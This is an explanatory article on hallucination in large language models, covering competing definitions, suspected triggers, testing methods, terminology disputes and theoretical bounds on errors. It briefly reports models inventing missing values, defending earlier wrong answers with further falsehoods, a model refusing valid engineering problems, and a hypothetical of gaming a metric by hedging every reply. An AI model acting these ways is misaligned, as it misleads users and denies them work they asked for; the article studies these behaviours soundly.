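# Hallucination in large language models: definitions, triggering conditions, and the evidence from mathematics and deduction

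## What hallucination is and how a claim about its causes is tested

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes state false or unsupported things as though they were established, which researchers call hallucination. A school maths problem gives a simple example. In a contest of ten problems, a student gains 5 points for each correct answer and loses 2 for each incorrect one. Olivia answered all ten and scored 29; how many did she get right? The answer is 7, because 7 × 5 − 3 × 2 = 29. In *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed the two point values, leaving only the information that correct answers add points and incorrect ones subtract them. The model given this version made up point values and returned a number.

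Without the point values, the question has no single right answer. If a correct answer earned 12 points and an incorrect one lost 1, a score of 29 would mean 3 correct answers. If a correct answer earned 4 and an incorrect one lost 7, it would mean 9. A sensible reply would be to ask for the missing values, to say that the question can't be answered without them, or to give the formula (29 + 10*b*)/(*a* + *b*) for the number Olivia got right, where *a* is the points gained for a correct answer and *b* the points lost for an incorrect one. The model's number is a hallucination in a plain sense, an unsupported claim given without any sign of doubt, and it would be one even if the made-up values happened to be 5 and 2.

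### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model writes in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. It computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. This process does not require checking whether the sentence is true. The model also continues from its own earlier words, including any mistakes. *How language model hallucinations can snowball* tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA2-70b-chat, all now several generations old. It reports that after a wrong answer, the models generated further false statements to support it, which they could often identify as false in a separate session.

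The probabilities come from training. During pretraining, developers adjust the model until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) points out that spelling follows patterns that recur everywhere, which makes it easy to learn this way, while a stranger's birthday is hard to learn because it follows no pattern. A model can learn what a sentence about a birthday looks like even if the date never appeared in its training text.

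Developers then train the model further, for example on people's ratings of its replies. Another method, reinforcement learning with checkable answers, rewards the model when its final answer matches a known correct one. Developers have used it to build reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer. These steps sometimes show where the model fills a gap in the question. *SOMA* (Qian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gave a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the expression (2112 − )²/169, with nothing after the minus sign. The model's reasoning mentioned the blank, but the model still hallucinated a value for it. It put in 6, the smallest number that makes the result whole, and answered 26,244. *Pause or Fabricate?* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that this pattern is common. Phrases like "we need to know" appear in the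 first half of a reply, and "let us assume" follows soon after.

Instead of guessing, a model can abstain, either by declining to answer or by stating that the answer is unknown or cannot be determined. Kalai and colleagues note that most popular benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) give an abstention the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Abstention is different from calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model assigns 70% confidence to each of a hundred answers, about seventy of them are correct. Good calibration does not by itself prevent hallucination, because a model may accurately assign 30% confidence to a date and then state the date without expressing any doubt.

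### How the word changed its meaning

The word "hallucination" had a narrower meaning when researchers first applied it to generated text. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) traces that use to work on machine translation in the late 2010s, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2021) studies two kinds that occur without any tampering with the input. "Detached" output is unrelated in meaning to the source, and "oscillatory" output repeats a phrase many times.

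Summarisation needed a finer classification, since a summary can be faithful to an article in some sentences and wrong in others. Researchers came to distinguish intrinsic hallucination, which contradicts the source, from extrinsic hallucination, which the source neither supports nor contradicts. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) applies the same terms to translation. If an article reports that a company missed its revenue forecast, a summary saying that the company beat the forecast contains an intrinsic hallucination. A summary that adds the year the company was founded, which the article never gives, contains an extrinsic hallucination, though the year may well be correct.

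Chatbots often answer without a source document, so their answers can be compared only with the world. This leads to a second distinction, between faithfulness (agreement with the text or instructions supplied) and factuality (agreement with the facts of the world). *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) gives examples of both kinds of failure. A model fails on factuality if it names Jeddah as the capital of Saudi Arabia, and on faithfulness if it is asked to translate a sentence into Arabic but replies with a different sentence in English. The paper also classifies working out 5 + 5 × 5 as 50 as a faithfulness failure, on the ground that the model's logic is inconsistent. This classification is odd, and researchers disagree about whether a wrong sum is a hallucination at all.

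The term "hallucination" is now used broadly. *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies it to any output that diverges from the user's input, contradicts what the model wrote earlier or conflicts with established knowledge. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of lecture notes from an MIT course, defines it more broadly still, as "false information that a language model outputs". The software developer Simon Willison has approvingly quoted a complaint that such broad use has made the term "nearly worthless".

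The same reply can also count as a hallucination under one definition but not another. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that reads a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, it replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A specialist in summarisation might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a specialist in question answering might not because it is true. A hallucination rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition it is based on.

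### Four suspected triggers

A trigger is a feature of the prompt (the text a user gives the model) that is said to make the model hallucinate more often than it would on the same question without that feature. Four triggers come up often in this field.

Uncertainty can lead to hallucination. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for, each gave a different wrong name and none answered "I don't know". Models can also hallucinate when making inferences. For example, a model given a text that says a company has bid for a rival may conclude that the company owns the rival. *Sources of LLM Hallucination in Natural Language Inference* (2023) attributes such errors to what models memorise in pretraining and to how often words occur in the pretraining data. Negation can cause errors too. A model asked which of four animals is not a mammal might name a mammal. Asher and Bhar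 (2024), in *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, argue that the way models represent "not" internally leads to answers that logic rules out. In arithmetic, a model may multiply two long numbers and give a product with several wrong digits, in the same tone as a correct one.

These features rarely occur alone. Olivia's problem lacks information and requires both inference and calculation, so a wrong answer does not show which of the three caused the error.

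### What a test of a trigger needs

To test whether a feature of a question causes hallucination, a researcher can use a matched pair, which is two versions of the question that differ only in that feature. Suppose a model gives wrong answers to 80 of 100 questions containing the word "not". The researcher then rewrites the questions without the negation, keeping the subject and the correct answer of each. If the model still gets 80 wrong, negation has added nothing, and the questions were hard for other reasons. If it gets 50 wrong, negation has added 30 percentage points to the error rate. The error rate without the feature is called the base rate, and until the researcher measures it, there is no way to tell how much of the 80% is due to negation.

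Writing such pairs takes care, because deleting "not" usually changes the right answer. If a list contains three mammals and a lizard, "Which of these is not a mammal?" and "Which of these is a reptile?" have the same answer, but the second question may be easier for reasons unrelated to negation.

*Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) compares two prompts built on the same problem, which asks for a total in dollars but gives no price. When the prompt adds that Jones was born in Ohio, the model replies that the total cannot be determined. When the prompt instead adds that Jones sells each item for $3, a price with no basis in the original problem, the model multiplies it by 14 and answers 42. The problem and the form of the added clause stay the same, so the usable number must account for the change. One pair shows only that this can happen, and measuring how often it does requires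 many pairs.

A large sample does not make up for the lack of pairs. Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good Query?*, analysed 369,837 queries to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They had the model answer six paraphrases of each query and graded the query's risk by how many answers were wrong. Queries that lacked specifics had 2.4 times the odds of falling into a riskier grade, and queries with negation had 1.4 times the odds. These figures are adjusted for other features of wording, but not for the dataset each query came from. A vague question may also concern an obscure subject, which adjusting for wording does not correct for. Watson and colleagues present the results as associations and leave experiments for later work, which seems right. The figures are a good guide to which features deserve a controlled test.

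Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, ran a test of that kind on missing information. They took 142 factual questions and removed from each the thing it was about, so that a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Five open-weight models (models whose makers publish them for anyone to run) answered both versions, which makes 710 replies to each. The result depends on the denominator:

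| | Complete question | Incomplete question |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, as a share of all prompts | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of attempted answers | 39.1% | 52.0% |
| Model asked for clarification or declined | 1.7% | 33.7% |

When the information was removed, the models gave slightly fewer wrong answers across all prompts because they gave far fewer answers. The answers they did give were wrong more often. The cleanest comparison uses the 469 cases in which a model answered both versions of a question. In 97 of these, the answer went from right to wrong when the information was removed, and in 20 it went from wrong to right.

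The measured effect also depends on the definition of hallucination. About a quarter of the wrong answers contained a hedge such as "I think" or "might". If only unhedged errors count as hallucinations, the rates among attempted answers drop to roughly 30% and 38%, and the effect of the missing information shrinks from 13 points to 7, even though the replies are the same.

Two raters marked the answers. Many replies only asked which chief or which team the user meant, and the raters at first marked most of these as incorrect, although the written rules counted them as abstentions. Because both raters did this consistently, the usual check on whether raters agree did not catch the mistake. Sadi and colleagues later reclassified 247 replies, 238 of which were responses to incomplete questions. Without this correction, the error rate on those questions would have been around two thirds, and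 missing information would have looked like a much stronger trigger than it is.

Even when a scoring rule is applied correctly, the result depends on which rule was chosen. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026), a study of solvable and unsolvable maths problems, uses a judge that decides only whether the model ended by treating the problem as solvable. Tong and colleagues sort replies into five kinds and score them from 0, for silently making something up, to 100, for asking for the missing premise. They would give 75 to a reply to Olivia's problem that gives only the formula in *a* and *b*. Under the first study's yes-or-no rule, that reply counts as an attempt to solve an unsolvable problem, as does the reply that made up the point values.

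Base rates are just as necessary when the desired behaviour is refusal. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems, each with a valid version and a version made physically impossible by one changed detail, such as a load greater than the beam can carry. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 of the impossible problems. It was not detecting the impossibility, since it also rejected 14 of the valid ones, each time citing the difficulty of computing by hand.

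The same experiment shows how quickly a finding can become outdated. With no warning that a problem might be flawed, Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 rejected 2 of the 30 impossible problems, its Opus 4.8 rejected 7, Opus 5 rejected 23, and Opus 5.5 rejected all 30, as did OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra. Depending on which model they tested, a researcher could have concluded that language models almost never reject an impossible problem or that they always do. Many of the best-known experiments on hallucination date from 2023 and 2024 and used models older than any of these, so every result should be reported with the name of the model and the date of the test.

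## The dispute over the definition

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, compared the definitions used in 91 text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title, all from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. In 36 of the papers, any factual error is a hallucination, and in 32 the error must also be confident or plausible. Another 19 apply the word to output that departs from a supplied document, and the remaining 4 to output that contradicts itself. An earlier review by Maleki and colleagues, who searched fourteen bibliographic databases in 2024, also found no consistent usage, as Müller, Steiger and colleagues note in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026).

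### Unsupported by the source

Researchers who work on summarisation judge a summary against the document and nothing else. Liu and colleagues trace this definition to Maynez and colleagues (2020), for whom a summary contains a hallucination if any part of it lacks support in the document, even if that part is true. One of the papers in the audit by Kim and colleagues accordingly has the title *Hallucinated but Factual!*

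Counting a true statement as a hallucination makes sense for summarization, though it may sound perverse. A lawyer who asks for a summary of a contract wants to know what is in the contract. If the summary mentions a thirty-day notice period that isn't in the contract, it misleads the lawyer, even if the law requires thirty days anyway. The definition is also practical, since a person needs only the source document to check a summary for hallucinations.

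A definition based on support from a source document can't classify a chatbot's answer when there is no document. It also needs a rule for whether a document supports statements that it entails but doesn't contain, meaning statements that must be true if the document is. Suppose a company reports revenue of $2 million last year and $3 million this year. Most readers would accept that the report supports the statement that revenue rose by half, even though the report doesn't say so. The rule matters a great deal in mathematics, where almost every line of a solution is entailed by the problem but not stated in it.

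### False in a specified world

Liu and colleagues try to unify the existing definitions. They say a reply contains a hallucination if at least one claim visible to the user is false in a reference world. The evaluator has to specify that world and three rules for using it beforehand.

The reference world is whatever settles what is true. Formally, it is a triple *W* = (*S*, *H*, *R*), where *S* is a set of possible states, *H* is a set of possible histories (instructions, dialogue, logs) and *R* is a set of rules about which states can go with which histories. In chess, the states are positions on the board, the histories are the moves so far, and the rules are the rules of chess. In summarisation, the document plays this part. The view function *V* picks out the portion of the world that bears on the question, and testers use it to set what the model can see: a whole document, a few retrieved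 pages or nothing at all. The conflict policy *P* ranks the sources in case they disagree. The truth function *T* then takes each claim *c* in the reply to an input *x* and returns true, false or unknown. If *C*(*y*) is the set of claims in a reply *y*, the reply contains a hallucination exactly when

*T*(*x*, *c*) = false for at least one *c* in *C*(*y*).

The choice of conflict policy can by itself determine whether a reply counts as a hallucination. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a user writes that Freedonia lies on the east coast above New York and asks for its capital. The model also receives an encyclopedia entry describing Freedonia as a fictional country from a Marx Brothers film, with no real capital. The model replies that the capital is Freedstadt and that two million people live in Freedonia. Liu and colleagues rank the encyclopedia above the user, so the claim about the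 capital is false and the reply contains a hallucination. If the user's message ranked higher, Freedonia would be treated as a real place whose capital nobody had named. The claim would then be unknown instead of false, and the same reply would not count as a hallucination.

The framework also separates hallucination from other failures, such as planning errors. Suppose a user tells an agent, a program that acts on the user's behalf, to click "Submit" on a web page that has only the buttons "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". If the agent reports clicking a "Submit" button, it has hallucinated the button, but if it correctly lists the two buttons and then presses "Cancel", it has made a planning error.

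The framework's main gap is that its formula counts only false claims, not unknown ones. It therefore leaves out an extrinsic hallucination, such as a founding year that the article never gives, unless the tester declares the article a complete account of the world. Liu and colleagues declare the article complete in their summarisation example, but in the Freedonia example they mark the population as unknown and don't count it. They accept that unknown and hedged claims may need separate rules.

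The formula also doesn't match the explanation that goes with it. Liu and colleagues describe hallucination as a fault in the model's internal picture of the world, and they exclude errors that come from incentives, such as those of a model trained to sound sure when it is uncertain. But the formula depends only on the reply, and both kinds of error can produce the same false sentence. The formula can therefore be used to mark answers, but finding the cause of an error takes other evidence.

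### Confident and wrong

Kim and colleagues argue for a stricter definition, under which a hallucination is a confident incorrect answer. They count an answer as confident if it doesn't explicitly express doubt, regardless of the probabilities the model computed. They argue that current models write fluently almost all the time, so requiring an error to sound plausible would exclude almost nothing. They also argue that a wrong answer stated without doubt is more dangerous than one that comes with "I'm not sure", because it gives the reader no cue to check it.

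Kim and colleagues surveyed 24 researchers who had each been first author on a hallucination paper. Of these, 23 thought that hallucination and uncertainty should be kept apart, but only 4 said that they had done this in their own work.

Ordinary readers seem to care about presentation too. Müller and colleagues had 193 people rate chatbot replies on a scale from −1 to +1. The average was 0.34 for factual accuracy but only 0.09 for non-deceptive presentation. The sessions were designed to provoke hallucinations, and nobody checked the replies against the facts, so the scores measure impressions rather than error rates.

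Liu and colleagues reply to those who treat hallucination as mainly a problem of confidence by arguing that a well-calibrated agent can still misread its environment. Suppose an agent fails to register the Submit button on a web page. If it is well calibrated, it may say that it is unsure how to continue. It has then avoided a hallucination, but the task still fails because its picture of the page is wrong. They are right that calibration can't fix this, but the example doesn't count against the stricter definition, since nobody claims that every failure is a hallucination.

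A bigger difficulty is that a model could add "I am not sure" to every reply and have a hallucination rate of zero under this definition, without getting one more answer right. Readers also couldn't use its warnings to decide which answers to check. Kim and colleagues recommend reporting expressed uncertainty separately, which would at least make such a model easy to spot.

### Asking the same question again

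Kim and colleagues divide hallucinations further with what they call a re-elicitation test. The tester re-asks a question the model got wrong in many equivalent forms. Some paraphrase the question without adding hints. Others change the instruction, for example to "Provide only the entity/date/name that answers the question", or the decoding settings, which control how random the choice of each token is.

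If any version produces the correct answer, the tester labels the question a "semantic illusion". The name comes from psychology. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know that it was Noah's ark. If no version produces the correct answer but at least one reply expresses doubt, the label is "expressed uncertainty". If no reply expresses doubt either, the label is "confabulation", a clinical term for the false stories that fill gaps in some patients' memory.

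The labels are meant to suggest a remedy. In a semantic illusion, the model can reach the right answer, and changing the prompt may be enough. In a confabulation, the model probably lacks the knowledge or can't access it, and needs outside information or more training. Of the 91 papers in the audit, 15% concluded that a model needed external knowledge, and most of those never tested a rephrased question.

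The labels apply to questions rather than single replies, so they can conflict with the definition. Suppose a model is asked when a bridge opened, and the right answer is 1934. If the model first replies "I'm not sure, maybe 1932" but answers 1934 to one paraphrase, the question is labeled a semantic illusion and counts as a hallucination, although the original reply was hedged. If the model instead first states flatly that the bridge opened in 1932, never answers 1934 to any paraphrase, and answers "I don't know" to one of them, the question is labeled "expressed uncertainty" and doesn't count as a hallucination, although the user received a false answer with no hedge.

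Kim and colleagues used these labels to re-evaluate 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. They used factual questions from two standard sets, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, and two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The methods include sampling several answers and checking for disagreement, examining the model's internal activity, and bringing in outside knowledge.

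Seven of the detectors work by estimating how uncertain the model is. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave their highest average hallucination score, 0.61, to expressed uncertainty, which doesn't count as hallucination under the stricter definition. Confabulations averaged 0.54 and semantic illusions 0.43. The detectors differed widely, with standard deviations of 0.2 or more, so this order is a tendency with many exceptions. Still, a detector can perform well by flagging replies that already express uncertainty.

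The gap is larger for correction. The uncertainty-based methods corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged, but only 2 to 4% of the confabulations. Methods with outside knowledge corrected about 20% of confabulations.

This result does not follow simply from defining a confabulation as a question on which rephrasing fails. Kim and colleagues point out that the methods were given only the original question, and that the gap also appears for methods that never rephrase anything. But confabulations may still just be the harder questions, on which any method would do worse.

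### How the labels depend on the rephrasings

A label depends on which paraphrases the tester tried. Another paraphrase may change a confabulation to a semantic illusion if the model answers it correctly, but the reverse cannot happen because earlier correct answers still count. Kim and colleagues therefore treat the confabulation rate as an upper limit on how much knowledge is inaccessible. In their data, the labels settled at about ten paraphrases and agreed well with the labels from the full set of thirty, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

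A single correct answer is weak evidence that a model knows something, though. On a typical semantic illusion, Gemma was right on only 17% of the versions and Llama on 13%. Some of these successes may be luck. A model guessing among ten equally likely answers would be right at least once in ten independent tries about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and the question would then count as one the model "knows". Kim and colleagues checked that their paraphrases didn't give the answer away, which rules out hints but not lucky guesses.

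The choice of instructions matters even more. With three instructions that asked only for an answer, 62% of the wrongly answered questions were semantic illusions and 36% were confabulations, so 98% counted as hallucinations. When Kim and colleagues added a fourth instruction telling the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain, confabulations fell to 4%, expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%, and the share that counted as hallucinations dropped to 68%. The original question and the model's reply to it could be identical in both cases.

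### Objections to the word itself

Some critics would drop the word "hallucination" because people hallucinate when they perceive something that isn't there, and a language model has no senses. The linguist Emily Bender made this objection in 2023. *Slang Sense of "Catfishing"* (Zimmer, 2024) reproduces a passage from a newspaper column in which she says that the term wrongly implies "perceptions and experiences" and makes light of a serious psychiatric symptom.

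"Confabulation" avoids the reference to the senses and fits the way a model fills a gap with something plausible. But it still comes from human psychology, and it suggests that something unusual happens when the model is wrong, although a model produces true and false sentences by the same process. Kim and colleagues also give the term a technical meaning, applying it to only one kind of error. They report that in a survey by Venkit and colleagues (2024), about 40% of researchers preferred a third word, "fabrication".

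The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater prefer the term "bullshit", in Harry Frankfurt's sense. A bullshitter doesn't care what is true, unlike a liar, who tries to hide the truth. They argue that ChatGPT is indifferent to truth whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it doesn't intend to tell the truth. If it has some, they come from its design, which aims at convincing text rather than accurate text. They call this "soft" bullshit, and reserve "hard" bullshit for cases in which the speaker also means to mislead people about its aims. In Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, they add that treating a program as an agent may shift blame away from its programmers and users. Bergstrom and Ogbunu had made a related argument in Undark's *ChatGPT Isn't Hallucinating. It's Bullshitting* (2023), but they attributed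 the indifference to the designers.

*Large language models and their big bullshit potential* (Fisher, 2024) partly accepts the claim that language models bullshit. It argues that a model does so when it answers a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true, but that suitable guardrails can prevent this. On this view, a model that checks its multiplication before replying isn't bullshitting. Developers also now use reinforcement learning with checkable answers, which makes it harder to maintain that models are designed only to produce convincing text. *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* (Routledge, 2025) objects that the label conflicts with good teaching practice and hinders efforts to reduce harm from AI in education. *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes* (Pantsar and Fabry, 2024) rejects "hallucination", "confabulation" and "bullshit", arguing that none of these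 metaphors helps anyone understand why chatbots get facts wrong.

The term "bullshit" is too broad for measurement. If a model is indifferent to truth, its correct answers are bullshit too, and Hicks, Humphries and Slater accept this. The term then describes how the system works and doesn't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, so researchers can't use it to measure how often a model errs.

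Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, go further and object to saying that a model "makes up" facts, "reasons" or even makes "mistakes", since these words treat a program as a person. They cite the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who wrote in 1976 that a programmer who names a routine "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what needs proving. He suggested naming it "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone still believes that it understands. Bender and Inie recommend describing a system's inputs and outputs and what people use it for. "Undesirable output" fits this advice because it does not imply a mind, but it also covers rude replies and leaked passwords, so a researcher would still have to say which undesirable outputs are false.

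Liu and colleagues reply to the critics that the word is now too well established to ban. Müller and colleagues take the criticisms seriously but point out that, whatever the name, people still meet confident falsehoods and have to decide what to do about them. Both replies seem right. The critics have a good case about how newspapers and companies should talk to the public, but a new word would not settle which model outputs it covers. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* objects that the label lumps together missing source material, unclear prompts, tampered training data and plausible text that nobody verified. This complaint is more useful to researchers, and a more precise definition can help address it whichever word is used.

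### Is a mathematical mistake a hallucination?

Even papers about mathematics disagree on what counts as hallucination. The audit by Kim and colleagues includes three examples. A study of word problems with missing information defines hallucination as confident error, while a study of how a bias towards certain digits leads to wrong numbers counts any factual error. Kim and colleagues place the third, a study of snowballing errors, under self-contradiction.

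The argument against calling a wrong calculation a hallucination is that the word "error" already covers it. Someone who multiplies 17 by 24 and gets 418 instead of 408 has made a slip but hasn't invented anything. If every slip counts as a hallucination, the term adds nothing to "wrong". The argument for calling it a hallucination is that a reader who trusts the wrong number will go on to use it, just as they would an invented date.

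Some mathematical output does involve invention, as when a model makes up the point values in Olivia's contest. The older distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination separates invention from contradiction fairly well. The answer 418 is intrinsic because it contradicts what the question entails, and the invented point values are extrinsic.

The re-elicitation test is awkward to apply to arithmetic. If a model gets 17 × 24 wrong but answers 408 when asked for 24 × 17, its error would be a semantic illusion. But a model can calculate a product it hasn't stored, so failing to produce 408 may show that it can't do the calculation in the space allowed, rather than that it lacks a fact. Kim and colleagues tested only factual questions, and none of their instructions invited the model to show its working. If a model multiplies correctly only when it writes out the steps, its errors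 would be confabulations under their instructions, but semantic illusions if the tester also allowed "work it out step by step", which gives no hint about the answer.

Five replies show where the definitions differ. The first is "17 × 24 = 418". The second is the same answer followed by "but I am not sure". The third reaches the right answer through false steps: 17 × 24 = 17 × 20 + 17 × 4 = 350 + 58 = 408. The two products should be 340 and 68, but the errors cancel. The fourth is "7", stated without any hedge, in reply to a version of Olivia's problem that omits the point values. In the fifth, a user asks for a proof that *n*² + *n* + 41 is prime for every whole number *n*, and the model writes one. The theorem is false, because *n* = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

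In the table, the source means the problem and everything it entails. The reference world means the problem and mathematics, with mathematics overriding the prompt if they conflict. The column for confident error applies the definition to the single reply, without any rephrasing. The last column uses a broader definition that includes unsupported claims but excludes hedged ones.

| Reply | Unsupported by the source | False in the reference world (Liu and colleagues) | Confident and wrong (Kim and colleagues) | False or unsupported, stated without doubt |
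|---|---|---|---|---|
| "17 × 24 = 418" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "418, but I am not sure" | Yes | No clear verdict | No | No |
| 408, reached through false steps | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| "7", with the point values missing | Yes | No | Yes, if the correct reply is "cannot be determined" | Yes |
| Proof of a false theorem | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the correct reply is that the theorem is false | Yes |

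Liu and colleagues exclude vague hedges from their framework and would judge an uncertain claim only if it stated a definite probability, such as "70% likely". They would count the false steps on the way to 408 as hallucinations only if the user could see them. The answer "7" to Olivia's problem does not count, because its truth is unknown and the formula excludes claims whose truth is unknown. If the model had written that the problem *determines* the answer 7, that claim would be false and the reply would count.

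Kim and colleagues compare the model's answer with a known correct one, so false steps don't count if the final answer is right. Their test covers problems with no answer only if the tester decides in advance that "cannot be determined" is correct. For the false theorem, the result depends on how the tester ranks sources. A tester who ranked the user's prompt highest would have to accept the theorem as true and could object only to the proof. The proof must still contain at least one wrong step, because valid steps from true premises can't lead to a false conclusion.

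The same differences change the rate a study reports. For example, a test might have 80 complete problems and 20 that lack a necessary number. On the complete problems, a model gives 60 right answers with sound working, 8 right answers with a false step, 9 flat wrong answers and 3 hedged wrong ones. On the incomplete problems, it gives a definite number 15 times and says 5 times that the answer can't be determined. Measured by support from the source, the hallucination rate is 35%, or 32% without the hedged errors. Counting only claims that are false in the reference world gives 17%, with the 3 hedged replies undecided. Counting confident wrong answers gives 24%, or 11% if the tester excludes the 20 incomplete problems because they have no answer to compare with.

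Suppose the developer trains the model to add "I am not sure" to its 9 confident errors and to the 15 numbers it gave for incomplete problems, and nothing else changes. The rate of confident wrong answers falls from 24% to zero, while the rate of unsupported replies stays at 35%. The model solves no more problems than before, but its users now get a warning with every wrong final answer. They get no warning with the 8 right answers that contain a false step, which a test that marks only final answers would miss.

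## What mathematical theory proves about unavoidable errors

Several researchers have tried to prove that language models must make errors, however large or carefully trained they are. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues offered one such proof in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), and a revised version appeared in Nature in 2026. They avoid the dispute over definitions by sorting all plausible texts into valid texts and errors. An error is any text that contains a falsehood, hedged or not, so the term covers both a wrong answer to a multiplication problem and an invented birthday. "I don't know" counts as valid.

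### From judging text to writing it

Some models make no errors, such as one that always writes "I don't know" or one that only recites documents from an error-free training set. But neither matches the probabilities of the training text as a whole, which is the goal of pretraining. The theorem is about models that come reasonably close to this goal.

The proof compares writing with a task that looks easier, judging whether a given text is valid. Half the items in an imaginary test are valid texts, drawn as they occur in the training text, and half are errors picked at random. A language model can take this test because it assigns a probability to every text. If |*E*| is the number of possible errors, the model labels a text "valid" when its probability is above 1/|*E*|, and "error" otherwise. Let *m* be the share of items that it labels wrongly. Kalai and colleagues prove that

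error rate ≥ 2*m* − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ.

The error rate is the probability that a text written by the model is an error, and |*V*| is the number of valid texts. The last term, δ, compares the total probability that the model gives to the texts it labels "valid" with the share of the training text that those texts make up.

The factor of 2 appears because valid texts and errors each make up half of the test. If the model labels an error "valid", it writes that error with a probability above 1/|*E*|, while the error makes up only 1/(2|*E*|) of the test. Now suppose the model labels some valid texts "error", and these make up 30% of the training text and so 15% of the test. If δ is zero, the model also puts 30% of its own probability on texts below the threshold. Valid texts can take up very little of that, since there are only |*V*| of them and each gets at most 1/|*E*|, so nearly all of the 30%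 must go to errors.

For example, someone asks when a person was born, and the model has never read about that person. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". Suppose text answering such questions gives the right date 60% of the time and "I don't know" the other 40%. A model that has learned this pattern says "I don't know" 40% of the time and spreads the remaining 60% evenly over 365 dates, or about 0.16% each. This is below the threshold of 1/364, or about 0.27%, so the model labels every date "error", including the right one. The right date makes up 30% of the test, so *m* is 0.3, and δ is zero. The theorem then requires an error rate of at least 0.6 − 2/364, or 59.5%. The actual rate is 59.8%, very close to the bound.

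In this example, the model invents a date most of the time even though its training text has no errors and many abstentions. Kalai and colleagues conclude that cleaning the training text and adding "I don't know" to it would not solve the problem. A model can avoid errors by departing from the probabilities of its training text. If this model always said "I don't know", it would make no errors, but δ would rise to 0.6 and the bound would drop below zero.

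Pretraining tends to push δ toward zero, because when δ is not zero, scaling all the probabilities above the threshold up or down by a common factor would improve the model's predictions. Kalai and colleagues treat δ as a weak measure of calibration. Later training can change calibration. The 2025 paper reprints OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning.

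### Facts that appear only once

To get a number from the theorem, one has to know *m*. Kalai and colleagues estimate the error rate directly for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Suppose the training text contains *N* answered or declined questions of this kind. A singleton is a question that the training text answers exactly once, and the singleton rate *s* is the number of singletons divided by *N*. With a probability of at least 99%,

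error rate ≥ *s* − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ,

where |*E*| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any of the questions has.

The proof uses a method that goes back to Alan Turing for estimating how much a sample has left out, a quantity Kalai and colleagues call the "missing mass". If 20% of the birthdays mentioned in a large sample belong to people who appear only once, there is about a 20% chance that the next birthday mentioned will belong to someone who isn't in the sample. The proof doesn't depend on the model forgetting these singletons, because a model that remembered them all perfectly would still have to guess about people it has never read about.

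Kalai and colleagues give the rule of thumb that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of them. The correction terms weaken this guarantee considerably in small collections. If δ is zero, the guaranteed error rate is about 18% for 100 million examples and under 8% for 1 million. For 10,000 examples, the bound is negative and guarantees nothing. In large collections, however, the bound can't be raised much, because a calibrated method described by Kalai and colleagues has an error rate hardly above the singleton rate.

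The theorem fits the observation that models rarely get a country's capital wrong, since capitals appear often in training text. It doesn't explain why models invent references to books and articles. Publications also tend to appear many times, in CVs, catalogues and bibliographies, so their singleton rate should be low. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the model itself, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

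### Weak models and hard problems

Unlike birthdays, the answers to arithmetic problems follow rules. Most products of two ten-digit numbers appear in no training text, but anyone who knows how to multiply can work them out. The singleton theorem assumes that the answer to one question gives no information about the next, so it doesn't apply to multiplication or logical deduction. The general inequality still applies to both, but a high *m* must then have another cause.

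One possible cause of errors is a model that is too weak for the task. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave answers as high as 7. The right answer is 1, and the question contains all the information needed to find it. But the model receives the word as tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes the letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out letter by letter and counted correctly.

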